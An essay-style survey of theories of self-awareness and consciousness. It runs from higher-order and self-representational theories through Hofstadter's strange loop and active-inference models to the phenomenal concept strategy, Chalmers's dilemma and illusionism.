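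Hakwan Lau and Brown have looked for real examples of a thought about seeing something without the matching visual activity, such as rare patients who have vivid visual hallucinations after damage to the early visual areas of the brain. These probably aren't clean cases, since later visual areas may still be active. The imaginary case still shows how close Rosenthal's theory is to illusionism. If a thought about seeing red is enough for an experience of red, the experience depends entirely on how the brain represents itself.

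### One state that represents itself

In Uriah Kriegel's self-representational theory, awareness of a state doesn't require a second state, because a single state represents both the tomato and itself. This might seem to start a regress in which the state must represent the tomato, its representing of the tomato, its representing of that, and so on. Kriegel answers that a thing can represent a whole by representing part of it. A photograph of someone's face is a photograph of that person, though it doesn't show their back. Likewise, one part of a brain state could represent another part and so represent the whole state. The self-printing program also shows that a text can refer to all of itself without containing a complete copy.

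Block's case doesn't arise in Kriegel's theory, because a state that represents itself must exist. But the state can still misrepresent itself. One part of it might register green while another part represents the first as a perception of red. Kriegel, like Rosenthal, then has to say which colour the person experiences. He also has to explain what makes activity in two parts of the brain a single state. He suggests that the two parts fire in synchrony, but synchrony seems a small thing to determine whether someone has an experience.

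### Self-awareness before reflection

Dan Zahavi thinks that people are aware of their experiences without representing them as objects. In *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Selfhood*, Zahavi (2018) calls this pre-reflective self-consciousness. When the cook looks at the tomato, it appears to her, and she is aware of her experience simply by having it. If she later reflects on the experience, she makes it an object of attention, but she was already aware of it. On this view, her awareness doesn't require a second mental act, so the regress can't begin.

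Marie Guillot objects that Zahavi conflates being aware of an experience with being aware of the person who has it and being aware that it belongs to that person. She thinks people can have the first without the others. Zahavi replies that he doesn't think ordinary experience includes all three, and that they occur together quite rarely, when people reflect. But he does think the most basic awareness involves a self in a very thin sense, which is the first-personal character of the experience and not a separate thing that has it. He accepts that much of the argument between people who believe in selves and people who don't is about how thin a "self" can be.

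Zahavi also cites Galen Strawson's argument that anyone who is aware of an awareness is also aware of its subject, because awareness is a property of a subject and to be aware of a property is to be aware of the thing that has it. A story by the philosopher John Perry, retold in *The Philosopher and the Beetle* (Wotton, 2024), shows that this argument establishes little. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. Until then he had been aware of the mess the shopper was making, and so in Strawson's sense aware of the shopper, without being aware that it was him.

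Zahavi stops the regress by treating the self-revealing character of experience as basic. This may accurately describe what experience is like, but it doesn't explain why the brain's processing of a tomato would reveal itself in this way when its control of blood pressure doesn't.

### Hofstadter's strange loop

Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts form a hierarchy, whereas the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thinks the levels of the mind loop back to the bottom. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), he uses "strange loop" for a system in which moving up through the levels unexpectedly leads back to the starting point.

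According to Hofstadter, the loop in the mind runs through symbols, patterns of brain activity that stand for things such as tomatoes, dogs and other people. Over the years, a child who watches the effects of their own actions also builds up a symbol for themselves. This "I" symbol affects what the person does. For example, a woman who thinks of herself as honest hands back a lost wallet, sees herself doing it, and becomes a little surer that she is honest. Neurons produce the symbol, and Hofstadter thinks the symbol is the best explanation of what many of the neurons do.

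He compares this with the method by which Gödel got arithmetic to make statements about itself. Gödel gave every formula a number. In a simple version, the sign "0" has the code 1 and "=" has the code 2, so the formula "0=0" has the codes 1, 2 and 1. To turn these into a single number, use them as powers of the first three prime numbers:

2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90

Anyone can get the formula back by factorising 90, so facts about formulas correspond to facts about numbers. For example, "formula 90 has three signs" corresponds to "90 has exactly three different prime factors". Gödel used a code of this kind to construct a sentence about whole numbers that, when read through the code, also states that the sentence itself has no proof.

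Hofstadter concludes from this that a system dealing only in numbers can refer to itself without anyone having designed it to. He also argues that the easiest way to explain why Gödel's sentence can't be proved within the system is to look at what it means, not at the formal steps. He thinks that, in the same way, a person's behavior is easier to explain by the "I" than by the neurons.

The comparison with Gödel's sentence would explain awareness only if it were closer. Something in the brain would have to play the part of Gödel's code, so that some patterns of activity stood for other patterns in the same brain. That is quite plausible, since neurons can respond to the activity of other neurons. But the brain would also have to use the code, whereas in arithmetic only mathematicians use it. A machine that printed every provable formula would print the same ones even if nobody had ever numbered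 them. The "I" symbol has to affect what the person does because of what it stands for, and the comparison can't show that it does.

Even if the brain uses its self-reference, it isn't clear why this would make it aware. Gödel's sentence is about itself and a self-printing program reproduces its own text, but neither is aware of anything. Hofstadter might say that they lack the brain's rich stock of symbols. If that is right, the symbols provide much of the explanation, and the loop explains less than his title suggests.

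### A system that infers the state of its own attention

Some neuroscientists have used active inference to build models in which self-reference has a specific function. Active inference, the approach behind Parr and Pezzulo's maze agent, treats perception and action as ways of finding the best explanation of the evidence. *Towards a computational phenomenology of mental action* (Sandved-Smith, Hesp and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to meta-awareness, the ability to notice what is currently on one's mind. Its example is someone who is trying to concentrate, drifts off, notices, and returns to the task.

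*On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated agent that has three levels and listens to a series of tones, a few of which are odd.

| Level | What its states are | What it controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | The tone is standard or odd | The agent's beliefs about the sound |
| Attention | The agent is focused or distracted | How much weight the agent gives to what it hears |
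| Meta-awareness | Meta-awareness is high or low | How much weight the agent gives to evidence about its own attention |

The agent prefers to be focused but sometimes becomes distracted. It can take a mental action to refocus only after it has worked out that it is distracted.

The weight that an agent gives to evidence is its precision, written γ. In models of this kind, γ acts as an exponent. If some evidence is r times as likely when the agent is distracted as when it is focused, then

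odds of distraction afterwards = odds beforehand × r^γ

Suppose the agent thinks it is four times as likely to be focused as distracted, so the odds of distraction are 1/4. It then receives evidence that is three times as likely if it is distracted. With high meta-awareness, say γ = 2, the odds become 1/4 × 3² = 2.25, a probability of 69%, so the agent concludes that it is distracted and refocuses. With low meta-awareness, say γ = 0.5, the odds become 1/4 × 3^0.5 ≈ 0.43, a probability of 30%, so the agent still believes it is focused while its mind wanders.

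In the simulation, the agent stayed distracted for longer when its meta-awareness was low. In that state, it noticed that it had drifted only when an odd tone surprised it enough to change its beliefs at every level, much as a sudden noise can interrupt a daydream. But Whyte and colleagues see the model mainly as a way to make concepts precise, and Sandved-Smith and colleagues left fitting it to human data for later. The researchers also supplied the categories "focused" and "distracted", much as Shlegeris supplied his agent with a notion of experience.

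Sandved-Smith (2025), in *A Computational Model of Minimal Phenomenal Experience (MPE)*, extends the model to the contentless awareness that Metzinger's meditators describe. The agent can now also form beliefs about its own level of meta-awareness, meaning how aware it is of the processes that produce its experience. This comes close to a mechanical version of awareness of awareness.

Sandved-Smith argues that the levels don't have separate points of view. On this account, one probability distribution contains the beliefs from every level, including beliefs about how other beliefs form, and the agent experiences all of them at once. This counts against the sceptical objection that each new level is a little observer watching the level below. It does less to show that there is a single experience, because one probability distribution can also cover the weather in ten cities, which nobody experiences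 together.

### The beautiful loop

Ruben Laukkonen, Karl Friston and Shamil Chandaria have proposed an active-inference theory of consciousness itself, in a 2025 paper called *A beautiful loop*. The name plays on Hofstadter's. In an interview, Laukkonen, in *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail*, explains its three conditions:

- **A unified model of reality.** The brain combines what it already believes with the errors in its predictions, and the result is a single model that includes the surroundings, the body and the self.
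- **Competition.** At every moment many interpretations of the evidence compete. An interpretation enters the model, and so becomes conscious, if the brain has high confidence in it and it fits with what the model already contains.
- **A loop.** The brain feeds the finished model back into the process that produced it. The model therefore contains information about itself, which is supposed to explain why people know that they know things.

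*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) calls the third condition "epistemic depth", meaning that beliefs are shared throughout the system so that they apply to themselves. To make this precise, Laukkonen and his co-authors add a hyper-model that tracks how much confidence the brain places in its signals at every level, and how the levels relate to one another. Sandved-Smith's agent tracks the reliability of particular processes, whereas the hyper-model is supposed to cover all of them.

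Chandaria and colleagues, who include two of the theory's three authors, compare the loop with the way people hear their own voices and with microphone feedback. The voice comparison is more helpful because speakers who hear themselves mumbling can speak more clearly, whereas a microphone too close to its loudspeaker only produces a howl.

The loop is also the hardest of the conditions to test, as Laukkonen says. His evidence for it is that communication between distant parts of the brain breaks down when people lose consciousness, both under anaesthetics such as propofol and in experienced meditators who can briefly make themselves unconscious. A loop that covered the whole brain would need such communication, but so would a global workspace and integrated information, so the evidence doesn't favour the beautiful loop over these rivals.

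*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* also reports Lerchner's objection that loops like this one reproduce the structure of introspection without giving the system's states any meaning of their own. The objection resembles Searle's point that nothing is a symbol unless someone uses it as one. It is strongest against loops that serve no purpose for the systems that contain them.

### Whether more levels add anything

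A video camera pointed at its own monitor produces a corridor of screens within screens, each smaller than the one around it, until they are too small to show. Hofstadter experimented with this kind of video feedback but didn't consider it a strange loop in his sense, because the camera has no symbols. The corridor has more levels than Rosenthal's theory of consciousness requires, but nothing in the camera or the monitor uses the picture as information about either of them.

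Now suppose an engineer adds a chip that measures the brightness of the picture and narrows the lens when it is too bright. The chip's reading is about the system, and it can be wrong, for example when there is dust on the sensor. This is a crude self-model with only one level. It differs from the corridor because the system's estimate of itself changes what the system does.

Perry's definition of self-representation is similar. As Wotton explains it, information represents a creature as itself if the creature gets it in a way that normally carries information only about that creature, and uses it to guide actions that normally affect that creature. Perry had seen the trail of sugar all along, but he had no reason to stop and see to his sack until he realised that the trail was his own. Wotton argues that on the standard active-inference account of attention, even a beetle that can attend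 would explicitly represent itself. He finds this so surprising that he thinks one may have to give up that account, Perry's definition, or the intuition that beetles don't represent themselves. Whatever one gives up, a beetle can represent its own position without representing its seeing, so meeting Perry's definition isn't enough for awareness of awareness.

An extra level is useful if something it tracks varies and the system can respond to the variation. The meta-awareness level in Sandved-Smith's model is useful because how much the agent trusts evidence about its own attention affects how soon it notices that its attention has drifted. A fourth level that tracked the reliability of the third would help only if that reliability also changed in ways that mattered. Nothing in the system represents the settings of the highest level, so the series stops for much the same reason as in Rosenthal's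 theory. Fields and colleagues proved that adding levels could not make the system's model complete.

Attention can also change without the agent having a top-level estimate of itself. Idei, Suzuki and Yamashita (2026), in *Awareness of being*, simulated an agent that looks for food in a square space and keeps track of its own energy. After it had learned how its world works, they let it rest and watched its attention move between its present bodily state and imagined journeys. A number, W, multiplies the penalty for moving its beliefs away from what it expected, the D term in Parr and Pezzulo's formula. By changing W, they could keep the agent's attention on its present state, which they compare to mindfulness. Idei and colleagues call W "meta-attentional", but they set it from outside. Because W isn't something the agent believes about itself, the model shows control of attention without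 awareness of it.

Whyte and colleagues go further and propose a minimal theory of consciousness that doesn't require higher levels of this kind. They reviewed active-inference models of perception, emotion, sleep and meta-awareness to find what the models share, and concluded that what a person is conscious of corresponds to what their brain infers about the world, the body or the brain itself. In their theory, an inferred state is conscious if it is precise enough, and lasts long enough, to guide a choice between different actions, such as reporting that one did or didn't see a tone's source. The person need not make the choice, as long as the state could guide it. Whyte and colleagues regard this condition as necessary and sufficient for consciousness in humans and animals with similar brains, and leave open whether it applies to other systems.

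On this theory, awareness of awareness is just awareness with an unusual object. Someone who notices that they have been daydreaming is conscious of a state of their brain for the same reason that they can be conscious of a tomato. A further level of self-observation gives them something else to be conscious of, but it doesn't make the other levels conscious.

The theories disagree about the absent-minded driver. If her brain's estimate that the light was red was precise and stable enough that she could have reported it, Whyte and colleagues would say that she consciously saw it. Rosenthal would say that she did only if she also had a thought about seeing it. Asking her doesn't settle the matter, because the question may produce the thought.

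The minimal theory predicts that if a sense provides no reliable signals, people's experience in that sense should follow the course their expectations had already set. It also predicts that things people choose to attend to or look at should enter consciousness sooner. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, a team that includes Friston and Tononi, have since published an experiment on the subject, *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025). But a result in favour of active inference wouldn't show that higher-order states are unnecessary, since a higher-order theorist could accept that attention affects what people experience.

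### Perceiving without monitoring

Higher-order theories predict that a brain could process a stimulus well and still not experience it, if the state that represents the processing were missing. Blindsight looks like such a case. In the 1970s Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues studied D.B., a man who had lost part of his right visual cortex to surgery. He said he saw nothing in a large area on his left, but when they made him guess, he could point to spots of light there and tell an X from an O.

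But D.B.'s vision on that side was also much worse than normal, so his lack of experience might have come from weak visual signals rather than missing higher-order states. Ian Phillips has argued that people with blindsight may have faint, degraded experiences that they are reluctant to call seeing. If so, blindsight would not be a case of perception without awareness.

Lau and Richard Passingham avoided the first problem in 2006 by testing people with normal sight. They briefly showed a shape and then a second figure that partly masked it. People identified the shape equally well at two delays between the figures, but they more often said they had seen it at one delay than at the other. Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front and side of the brain, also differed between the two delays. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that the visual signals were equal in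 every respect, but comparing the two delays is much fairer than comparing D.B.'s two sides.

In 2014 Stephen Fleming and colleagues reported on seven patients with damage to the very front of the prefrontal cortex. On a visual task the patients were as accurate as other people, but their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. On a memory task their confidence was as good a guide as other people's. So the ability to monitor perception can fail while perception is intact, and the brain seems to monitor sight and memory separately.

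The patients may have seen just as much, since someone can have a vivid experience of a pattern and still be bad at judging whether they classified it correctly. If prefrontal states made seeing conscious, large prefrontal injuries should leave people reporting that they see little or nothing, but they usually don't. Defenders of higher-order theories reply that such injuries rarely destroy the whole area on both sides, so what remains may be enough.

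Magnetic stimulation can briefly disturb the prefrontal cortex of healthy people. In 2010, Elisabeth Rounis, Lau and colleagues applied it to the dorsolateral area on both sides and adjusted a visual task to keep people's accuracy constant. After the stimulation, people's ratings of how clearly they had seen the shapes predicted less accurately whether their answers were right.

In 2017 Daniel Bor, Anil Seth and colleagues tried to repeat this, first with separate groups for each type of stimulation and then by comparing each person with themselves. They found no impairment either time. They had excluded people whose answers were too extreme for a reliable score, for example because they gave nearly the same rating every time. When the researchers included these people, the impairment reappeared, which they took to mean that unreliable data had produced the original result. Eric Ruby, Brian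 Maniscalco and Megan Peters replied that the exclusions had made the experiments too weak to detect an effect of the expected size, and that including such people needn't create a false one. The effect may therefore be real but small. Even a successful replication wouldn't show whether stimulation changed what people saw, because the effect is on how well their ratings track their accuracy.

Whyte and colleagues note that prefrontal activity shrinks or disappears in many studies where people don't have to report anything, which suggests that some of it reflects reporting rather than the experience itself. However, researchers could tell what monkeys were seeing from recordings of their prefrontal cortex, even when the monkeys made no report. Whyte's model offers a way to reconcile these findings. When its simulated agent doesn't have to hold a stimulus in memory for a report, the agent's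 higher level is less active but still carries the information a report would need.

The largest recent test, reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025), wasn't designed for higher-order theories. Supporters of the two theories it tested agreed in advance on what would count as a failure. The consortium then used three methods to record the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at pictures.

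Global workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) found no second burst, although other areas responded clearly and the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the picture appeared. It also found that prefrontal activity carried information about only some features of the pictures people saw. Integrated information theory's prediction that visual areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised also failed.

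The Cogitate Consortium points out that the missing prefrontal information is a problem only for some higher-order theories. If prefrontal cortex supplies the content of what people see, it should represent every feature they are conscious of. It doesn't have to repeat those details if it only makes people conscious of content represented at the back of the brain.

Rosenthal's answer to Block commits him to the more vulnerable position. If a higher-order thought with no visual state beneath it can be just like seeing red, the thought must represent everything the person experiences, down to the exact shade and the tilt of a line. He could still say that these thoughts occur outside prefrontal cortex. The result is less of a problem for a theorist who requires a real visual state and holds that the higher-order state only marks it as one's own or as reliable. But that theorist must accept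 that a person could be sure of seeing red without having that experience.

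## One brain state known in two ways

Graziano and Metzinger explain the mismatch between introspection and brain processing by how the brain represents itself, and both think introspection gives people a distorted picture. Many materialists, who hold that the mind is entirely physical, think introspection could be accurate. On their view, an experience of red is a brain state, and people have two kinds of concept for it. A neuroscientist thinks of it as a pattern of firing, and the person who has it thinks of it as *this* look. They hold that both ways of thinking can be correct, and that the mistake is to infer that the firing and the look are two different things.

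A phenomenal concept is a concept of an experience that a person forms by having that experience and attending to it. Someone who has never eaten a mango can learn how taste receptors respond to one, but still lacks the phenomenal concept of its taste. In 2005, Daniel Stoljar gave the name "phenomenal concept strategy" to explaining the mismatch by the nature of these concepts.

### Water and H₂O

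Materialists often compare experience with water. For most of history, people had a concept of water without knowing that it was H₂O. They couldn't have found this out by thinking about water, but it was still true. Materialists say that, in the same way, nobody can work out by reflection that seeing red is a particular brain state, but this doesn't show that it isn't one.

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, gives several reasons to doubt the comparison. The ordinary concept of water picks it out by properties such as being a clear, drinkable liquid. Once chemists have explained why H₂O is clear and liquid, nothing about water is left to explain. The ordinary concept of an experience picks it out by how it feels, which the neuroscientist's description seems to leave unexplained. Saul Kripke made the related point that people who think they are imagining water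 without H₂O may be imagining something that only looks and tastes like water, whereas anything that felt exactly like pain would be pain.

Balog (2012), a materialist, accepts in *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* that identifying experiences with brain states differs from identifying water with H₂O. Nobody who knows chemistry can make sense of the idea that water is a separate substance that always accompanies H₂O. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker imagined a "ghost water" that exists alongside H₂O and has all the same effects, but even then the word "water" would apply to both. The idea that experiences only accompany brain states does make sense, and some dualists believe it. Materialists therefore need to find something special about phenomenal concepts that explains why people see a gap here but not in chemistry.

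### What is special about phenomenal concepts

In 1990 Brian Loar suggested that phenomenal concepts are recognitional. A hiker may recognise a kind of cactus by its look, as "one of those", without knowing any botany. Loar thought that people recognise pain in a similar way, by how it feels, except that this feeling is the pain itself, whereas the cactus's look is not the cactus.

David Papineau compared phenomenal concepts to quotation marks. In "the word 'tomato' has six letters", the quotation marks contain the word the sentence is about. Papineau proposed in 2002 that a phenomenal concept has the form "the experience: —", with a real or imagined experience in the gap. Thinking about pain in this way involves something like pain, but thinking about nerve fibres does not. Papineau thought descriptions of the brain seem to leave the pain out because they don't use it, although they can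 still refer to it.

This can't be the whole explanation. The phrase "the word 'tomato'" contains the word it refers to and "the third word on the shopping list" doesn't, yet nobody concludes from this that they refer to different words. Anyone in doubt can look at the list, but people have no such easy way to check whether a feeling is a brain state.

Critics also pointed out that people can think "I am not having that experience now" and be right, which should be impossible if the thought has to contain the experience. Papineau revised his account in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts* partly to deal with this. When someone sees a bird in the garden, he suggests, their brain stores a sensory template that later sightings reactivate. The kind of information the person attaches to the template determines what it refers to. If they attach a missing claw, they are thinking of that particular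 bird, and if they attach a diet of seeds, they are thinking of its species. If they attach the fact that it vanishes when they shut their eyes and goes fuzzy when they are tired, they are thinking of the experience of seeing it. They can later move the information to a mental file that works without the template, which lets them think about a bird they are neither seeing nor imagining. The same step would let them think about an experience they aren't having.

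On this account, a concept refers to an experience because of what the concept is for, regardless of how the experience feels. *A posteriori physicalists get our phenomenal concepts wrong* objects that, if Loar and Papineau are right, thinking of pain in terms of how it feels reveals nothing about what it is to feel pain. That is hard to believe, since most people would say this is the one thing they do know about pain. Balog tries to avoid this result. She thinks the experience is literally part of the concept when people apply it to what they are feeling, so they know what the experience is like by having it. They don't learn from this that the experience is physical, because the concept doesn't describe it in physical terms.

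### The brain that studies itself

Battaglia and colleagues use Papineau's idea to explain why a brain has difficulty studying itself. When a neuroscientist watches someone's behaviour and scans their brain, "you are conscious" is a hypothesis that explains the neuroscientist's observations. The neuroscientist could test "you are tall" and "I am tall" with the same tape measure. But Battaglia and colleagues think nobody can test "I am conscious" the way they test "you are conscious", because a brain can't inspect itself across its own Markov blanket. A surgeon couldn't operate on their own motor cortex, because they would lose control of the scalpel, and nobody can hear the cells of their own auditory cortex firing.

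Many philosophers believe the opposite, that introspection gives each person evidence for "I am conscious" but no behaviour or brain activity could prove that someone else is. Battaglia and colleagues suggest that the two sides are talking about different versions of one hypothesis, a physical version and an introspective one. Perception can support only the physical version, and introspection only the introspective one. They find this paradoxical, because evidence for a hypothesis should support it however it is phrased. They think this may be why the hard problem doesn't seem to reduce to the easy ones. If people could test a single version both ways, the hard and easy problems would obviously be the same.

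The Markov blanket is too weak a barrier to support this argument, because people can still get evidence about their own brains through their senses. For example, neurophysiologists often play a cell's spikes through a loudspeaker, so a patient with an electrode in the right place could hear a cell firing in their own auditory cortex, though the clicks might make it fire again. The theorem of Fields and colleagues, which Battaglia's team quotes, rules out only a self-account that is both complete and tested.

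The two versions can also share evidence. Sightings of the morning star became evidence about the evening star once astronomers learned that both were Venus. Even a reliable correlation is enough. Suppose a volunteer reports a faint flash on 50 of 100 trials, and a certain pattern of brain activity occurs on 45 of those trials and on 5 of the others. When the pattern next occurs, there is a 90% chance that the volunteer will report a flash, so the recording is evidence about what introspection will find. Volunteers who watched their own recordings could compare the pattern with what they experienced, so the recording need not be evidence only about their reports. Battaglia and colleagues are probably right about a weaker claim, that nobody could work out from either kind of evidence alone what the other would show.

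### Watching one's own brain

In 1958 the philosopher Herbert Feigl imagined an "autocerebroscope", a device that shows people their own brain activity live while they attend to what they are experiencing. Some laboratories already show people a crude signal from their own brains, but scanners that track blood flow lag several seconds behind the neurons. Suppose the person looking at the tomato had a perfect version of the device.

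A person watching their own brain activity live on a screen would get much of the detail that introspection misses, but their introspection would reach no further than before. Reading the screen would also change the activity in their visual system, and the screen would then show those changes. Studying a recording afterwards would avoid this.

The device could correct some false reports, if the person also had a good theory of what the activity meant. One of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers might see that the position of the stockings had pushed her towards the right-most pair. Without the theory, she would see only spikes. The device could also cause new mistakes, because people might report whatever it led them to expect.

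The difference in character would almost certainly remain, as it probably would with a perfect inner readout of every spike. The person would find that the red of the tomato and the lines on the screen always changed together, but dualists and materialists both expect this correlation. Feigl thought that experiences are brain states. He didn't think the correlation would prove this, but he thought identity was the simpler interpretation.

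After years of practice, the person might learn to say "pattern 12" as readily as "red", without looking at the screen. But "pattern 12" would then be a second name for the look of red, and the person would still have to connect it with the pattern on the screen. Defenders of the phenomenal concept strategy would expect this, because they think the two ways of knowing the state remain separate however good the equipment is.

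### Trained reports and timescales

In 1996 the neuroscientist Francisco Varela proposed combining the two kinds of evidence systematically. He called his method neurophenomenology and offered it as "a methodological remedy for the hard problem". Researchers train people to describe their experiences carefully, use the descriptions to interpret brain recordings, and use the recordings to refine the descriptions.

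In a 2002 study by Antoine Lutz, Varela and colleagues, people looked at a pattern of dots until a three-dimensional shape appeared, and then described how ready they had been for it. With practice they settled on their own categories, such as steadily ready or distracted. When the researchers sorted the trials by these categories, they found differences in brain activity before the shape appeared that averaging all the trials would have hidden.

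The method can therefore reduce missing detail, and it lets researchers check reports against recordings. *Kafka, paranoic doubles and the brain* objects that trained people can still report only what they can reflect on, and that reflecting involves different brain circuits from the unreflective experience they are meant to describe. This is a serious problem for research on the self-awareness that Zahavi thinks comes before reflection, but it matters less for research on whether someone was distracted a second ago. In either case, the method connects experiences with brain activity without making them seem alike.

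Georg Northoff thinks time may connect experience and brain activity. *Brain paradox*, his comment on Battaglia's paper, is subtitled "Timescales matter!" His broader idea is that the two share a "common currency" because both have a structure in time. *Project for a Spatiotemporal Neuroscience* describes a study in which people touched either another person or a mannequin's hand. How much slow fluctuations outweighed fast ones in their resting brains predicted how differently their brains responded to the two kinds of touch.

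Researchers measure a brain region's timescale by shifting a copy of its recorded activity later in time. The timescale is the shift at which the copy's correlation with the original has fallen to 0.5. *Non-duality in brain and experience of advanced meditators* reports that timescales are longer when people's minds wander or they think about themselves, and shorter when they attend to sights and sounds. *The Self and Its Time* (Northoff and Horvat, 2022) connects the brain's spontaneous activity with the sense of being a self that continues through time.

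The review *Towards a comprehensive understanding of the processes underlying phenomenological continuity* calls the evidence linking self-related processing to the timing of brain activity compelling. But the link doesn't show that experience and brain activity have the same structure in time. A person can think about a thirty-year marriage in a second, so a brain doesn't need a long process to represent a long time. It is also unclear what the timing of neural activity could have in common with the look of red. Battaglia and colleagues discussed timescales and self-representation in their reply to comments on their paper.

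### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers uses two thought experiments to argue that no version of the phenomenal concept strategy can work. In the first, which Frank Jackson published in 1982, a scientist called Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. The second is about zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to people but have no experiences. Most defenders of the strategy accept that zombies are conceivable, meaning that reasoning alone can't rule them out, but deny that they are possible.

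Let P be the complete physical truth about the world, and let C be the claim that people's concepts have whatever special features the strategy relies on. Let E be people's epistemic situation, which includes whether their beliefs about experience are true, justified and informative. The strategy needs P to explain C, and C to explain E. Chalmers argues as follows:

1. Either one can conceive of P being true without C, or one can't.
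2. If one can, P doesn't explain C.
3. If one can't, zombies have the features in C.
4. Zombies don't share our epistemic situation, E.
5. If zombies have the features in C but don't share E, C doesn't explain E.
6. So either P doesn't explain C, or C doesn't explain E.

The second and fifth premises both assume that an explanation is incomplete if one can conceive of it being true without the thing it is meant to explain. Defenders of the strategy usually accept this standard, since it is why they think there is an explanatory gap between brains and experience. Chalmers also lets them describe C without mentioning experience, because otherwise zombies would lack the special features by definition.

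The fourth premise is the most controversial. When Mary's zombie twin leaves her room, she can learn to sort red things from green ones and can think "I am in this state now". Chalmers thinks she learns nothing like what Mary learns. He also imagines two zombies arguing about whether they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond how they function. The one who says they are seems to be wrong, although a person who said the same would be right.

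He applies the dilemma to Papineau's quotation account by asking what an engineer would expect. Suppose a machine can embed one of its own internal states in a thought. If the engineer replaced that state with a different one that did the same job, the machine couldn't detect the change, much as the gensym program couldn't detect a swap of R and G throughout. All it could know is that it is in *this* state. If the embedded state is an experience from the start, the thinker may well know what it is like, but then the account assumes what physics was supposed to explain.

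Luis Alejandro Murillo-Lara objects to this use of zombies. If sharing our epistemic situation requires having all our kinds of mental state, zombies don't share it simply because they lack one kind. Even if this is true, it doesn't help the strategy much, because the difference between us and zombies would then come from the missing state and not from the special features of our concepts.

Balog replies that C can be described in two ways, and that the answers depend on which one Chalmers has in mind.

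| How one describes the special features | Does physics explain them? | Do they explain our epistemic situation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In physical terms | Yes | No |
| In terms of experience | No | Yes |

A materialist accepts both rows but thinks they describe the same fact. She expects a gap between the two descriptions for the same reason that the original gap exists. Chalmers's argument therefore shows a second gap in our understanding, but not that anything is non-physical.

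This is a good defence of materialism, but it makes the strategy less persuasive. Someone who doubts that experiences are physical has no reason to accept that the two rows describe one fact, and so no reason to accept the physical explanation of why people find a gap. Balog admits this and calls the result a stalemate, in which each side can answer the other if allowed its own starting assumption. She thinks the only way to settle it is to compare the two world views as a whole, for example on how simple they are and how well they explain the mind's effects on behaviour.

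In *Response to Chalmers’ ‘The Meta-Problem of Consciousness’*, Papineau (2019) embraces Chalmers's dilemma. Like Balog, he already accepts that nobody can derive facts about experience from physical facts by reasoning alone, so one more such failure doesn't worry him. He also argues that this failure isn't why people are puzzled, because philosophers disagree about whether many other facts can be derived from physics, and nobody finds those facts baffling in the same way. He thinks people start out convinced that mind and brain are distinct, and so wonder how one "gives rise to" the other. Water is H₂O, so H₂O doesn't give rise to it in the way that fire gives rise to smoke.

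If Papineau is right, his argument also counts against explaining the difference in character by separate concepts alone. Having two concepts that can't be derived from each other would explain why nobody can deduce the look of red from a brain scan, but not why people are so sure that the look of red isn't in the scan. Papineau now thinks that this conviction may have several causes.

### Phenomenal concepts and self-models

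On Graziano's account, introspection is inaccurate, and people with a different model of attention would say different things. On the phenomenal concept account, a person's introspection could be perfectly accurate and their experience would still not seem neural, because introspective and physical concepts work separately. The person's mistake is to then infer that the experience and the brain state are two different things.

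Balog, in *Disillusioned*, argues that a self-model can't explain why experience seems mysterious without phenomenal concepts. She imagines yogis who can refer directly to some of their own brain states, although being in those states doesn't feel like anything. Their concepts of these states are as independent of physics as our concepts of experience, and they can't tell how the states come about either. But they wouldn't find the states mysterious in the way people find experience mysterious. Balog concludes that an opaque model of one's own states isn't enough. The explanation must also include people's acquaintance with their experiences, meaning that the experiences seem directly present and seem to reveal their own nature.

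However, Balog says the yogis admit that they have no idea what their states really are, whereas people tend to think there is nothing more to the look of red than what they can see. A self-model theorist could say that the yogis' model represents a state as having an unknown nature, while ours represents a state as having nothing hidden. Balog would probably reply that seeming to have nothing hidden is itself a matter of experience. This isn't obvious, because a computer can represent a list as complete.

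The two accounts can be combined, and Papineau's templates suggest how. A bird-watcher can think about the right bird while wrongly believing it migrates, because the template refers to the bird even if some of the attached information is false. Similarly, people could refer to their experiences correctly with phenomenal concepts while a crude self-model supplied the false belief that experiences aren't physical. The concepts would explain why nobody can deduce how red looks from a description of the brain, and the self-model would explain why people are convinced that no such description could be about the look of red.

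This is harder to fit with Balog's version. If an experience reveals what it is essentially like by being part of the concept, people have less room to be wrong about it. Byrne's *Do Phenomenal Concepts Misrepresent* describes a common view on which phenomenal concepts represent the intrinsic and essential properties of experiences. Someone who holds that view can say that people are wrong about what those properties are physically, but not that the self-model is wrong about how experiences feel.

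A combined account would still face Chalmers's dilemma. A zombie would have the same templates, attached information and self-model as the person it duplicates, and would insist just as firmly that its experiences weren't physical.

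## Whether explaining the reports explains the experience

Suppose neuroscientists finish what Graziano and the other self-model theorists have started. They can trace the remark "I'm having an experience of red, and I don't see how it could be neurons" from the light on a tomato to the movement of the speaker's tongue. They can also trace the causes of every other judgement the person makes about their own mind, including those the person never voices. Illusionists think this would leave nothing about experience to explain, while realists think the experience itself would still need explaining.

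### The argument from explained judgements

The argument that nothing would be left has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People's judgements about their experiences have a complete physical explanation.
2. That explanation doesn't refer to phenomenal properties, meaning what experiences are like from the inside.
3. If one can completely explain a belief in something without referring to the thing, the belief gives no reason to accept that the thing exists.
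4. So people's judgements about their experiences give no reason to accept that phenomenal properties exist.

Keith Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, compares beliefs about experience with beliefs about God or UFOs. Suppose fifty villagers report a flying saucer, and investigators find that all of them saw a weather balloon at sunset. The villagers may be sincere, but their reports are no longer evidence of flying saucers, because they would have said the same thing if there were none. Chalmers stated an argument of this kind in 1996, though he doesn't accept it.

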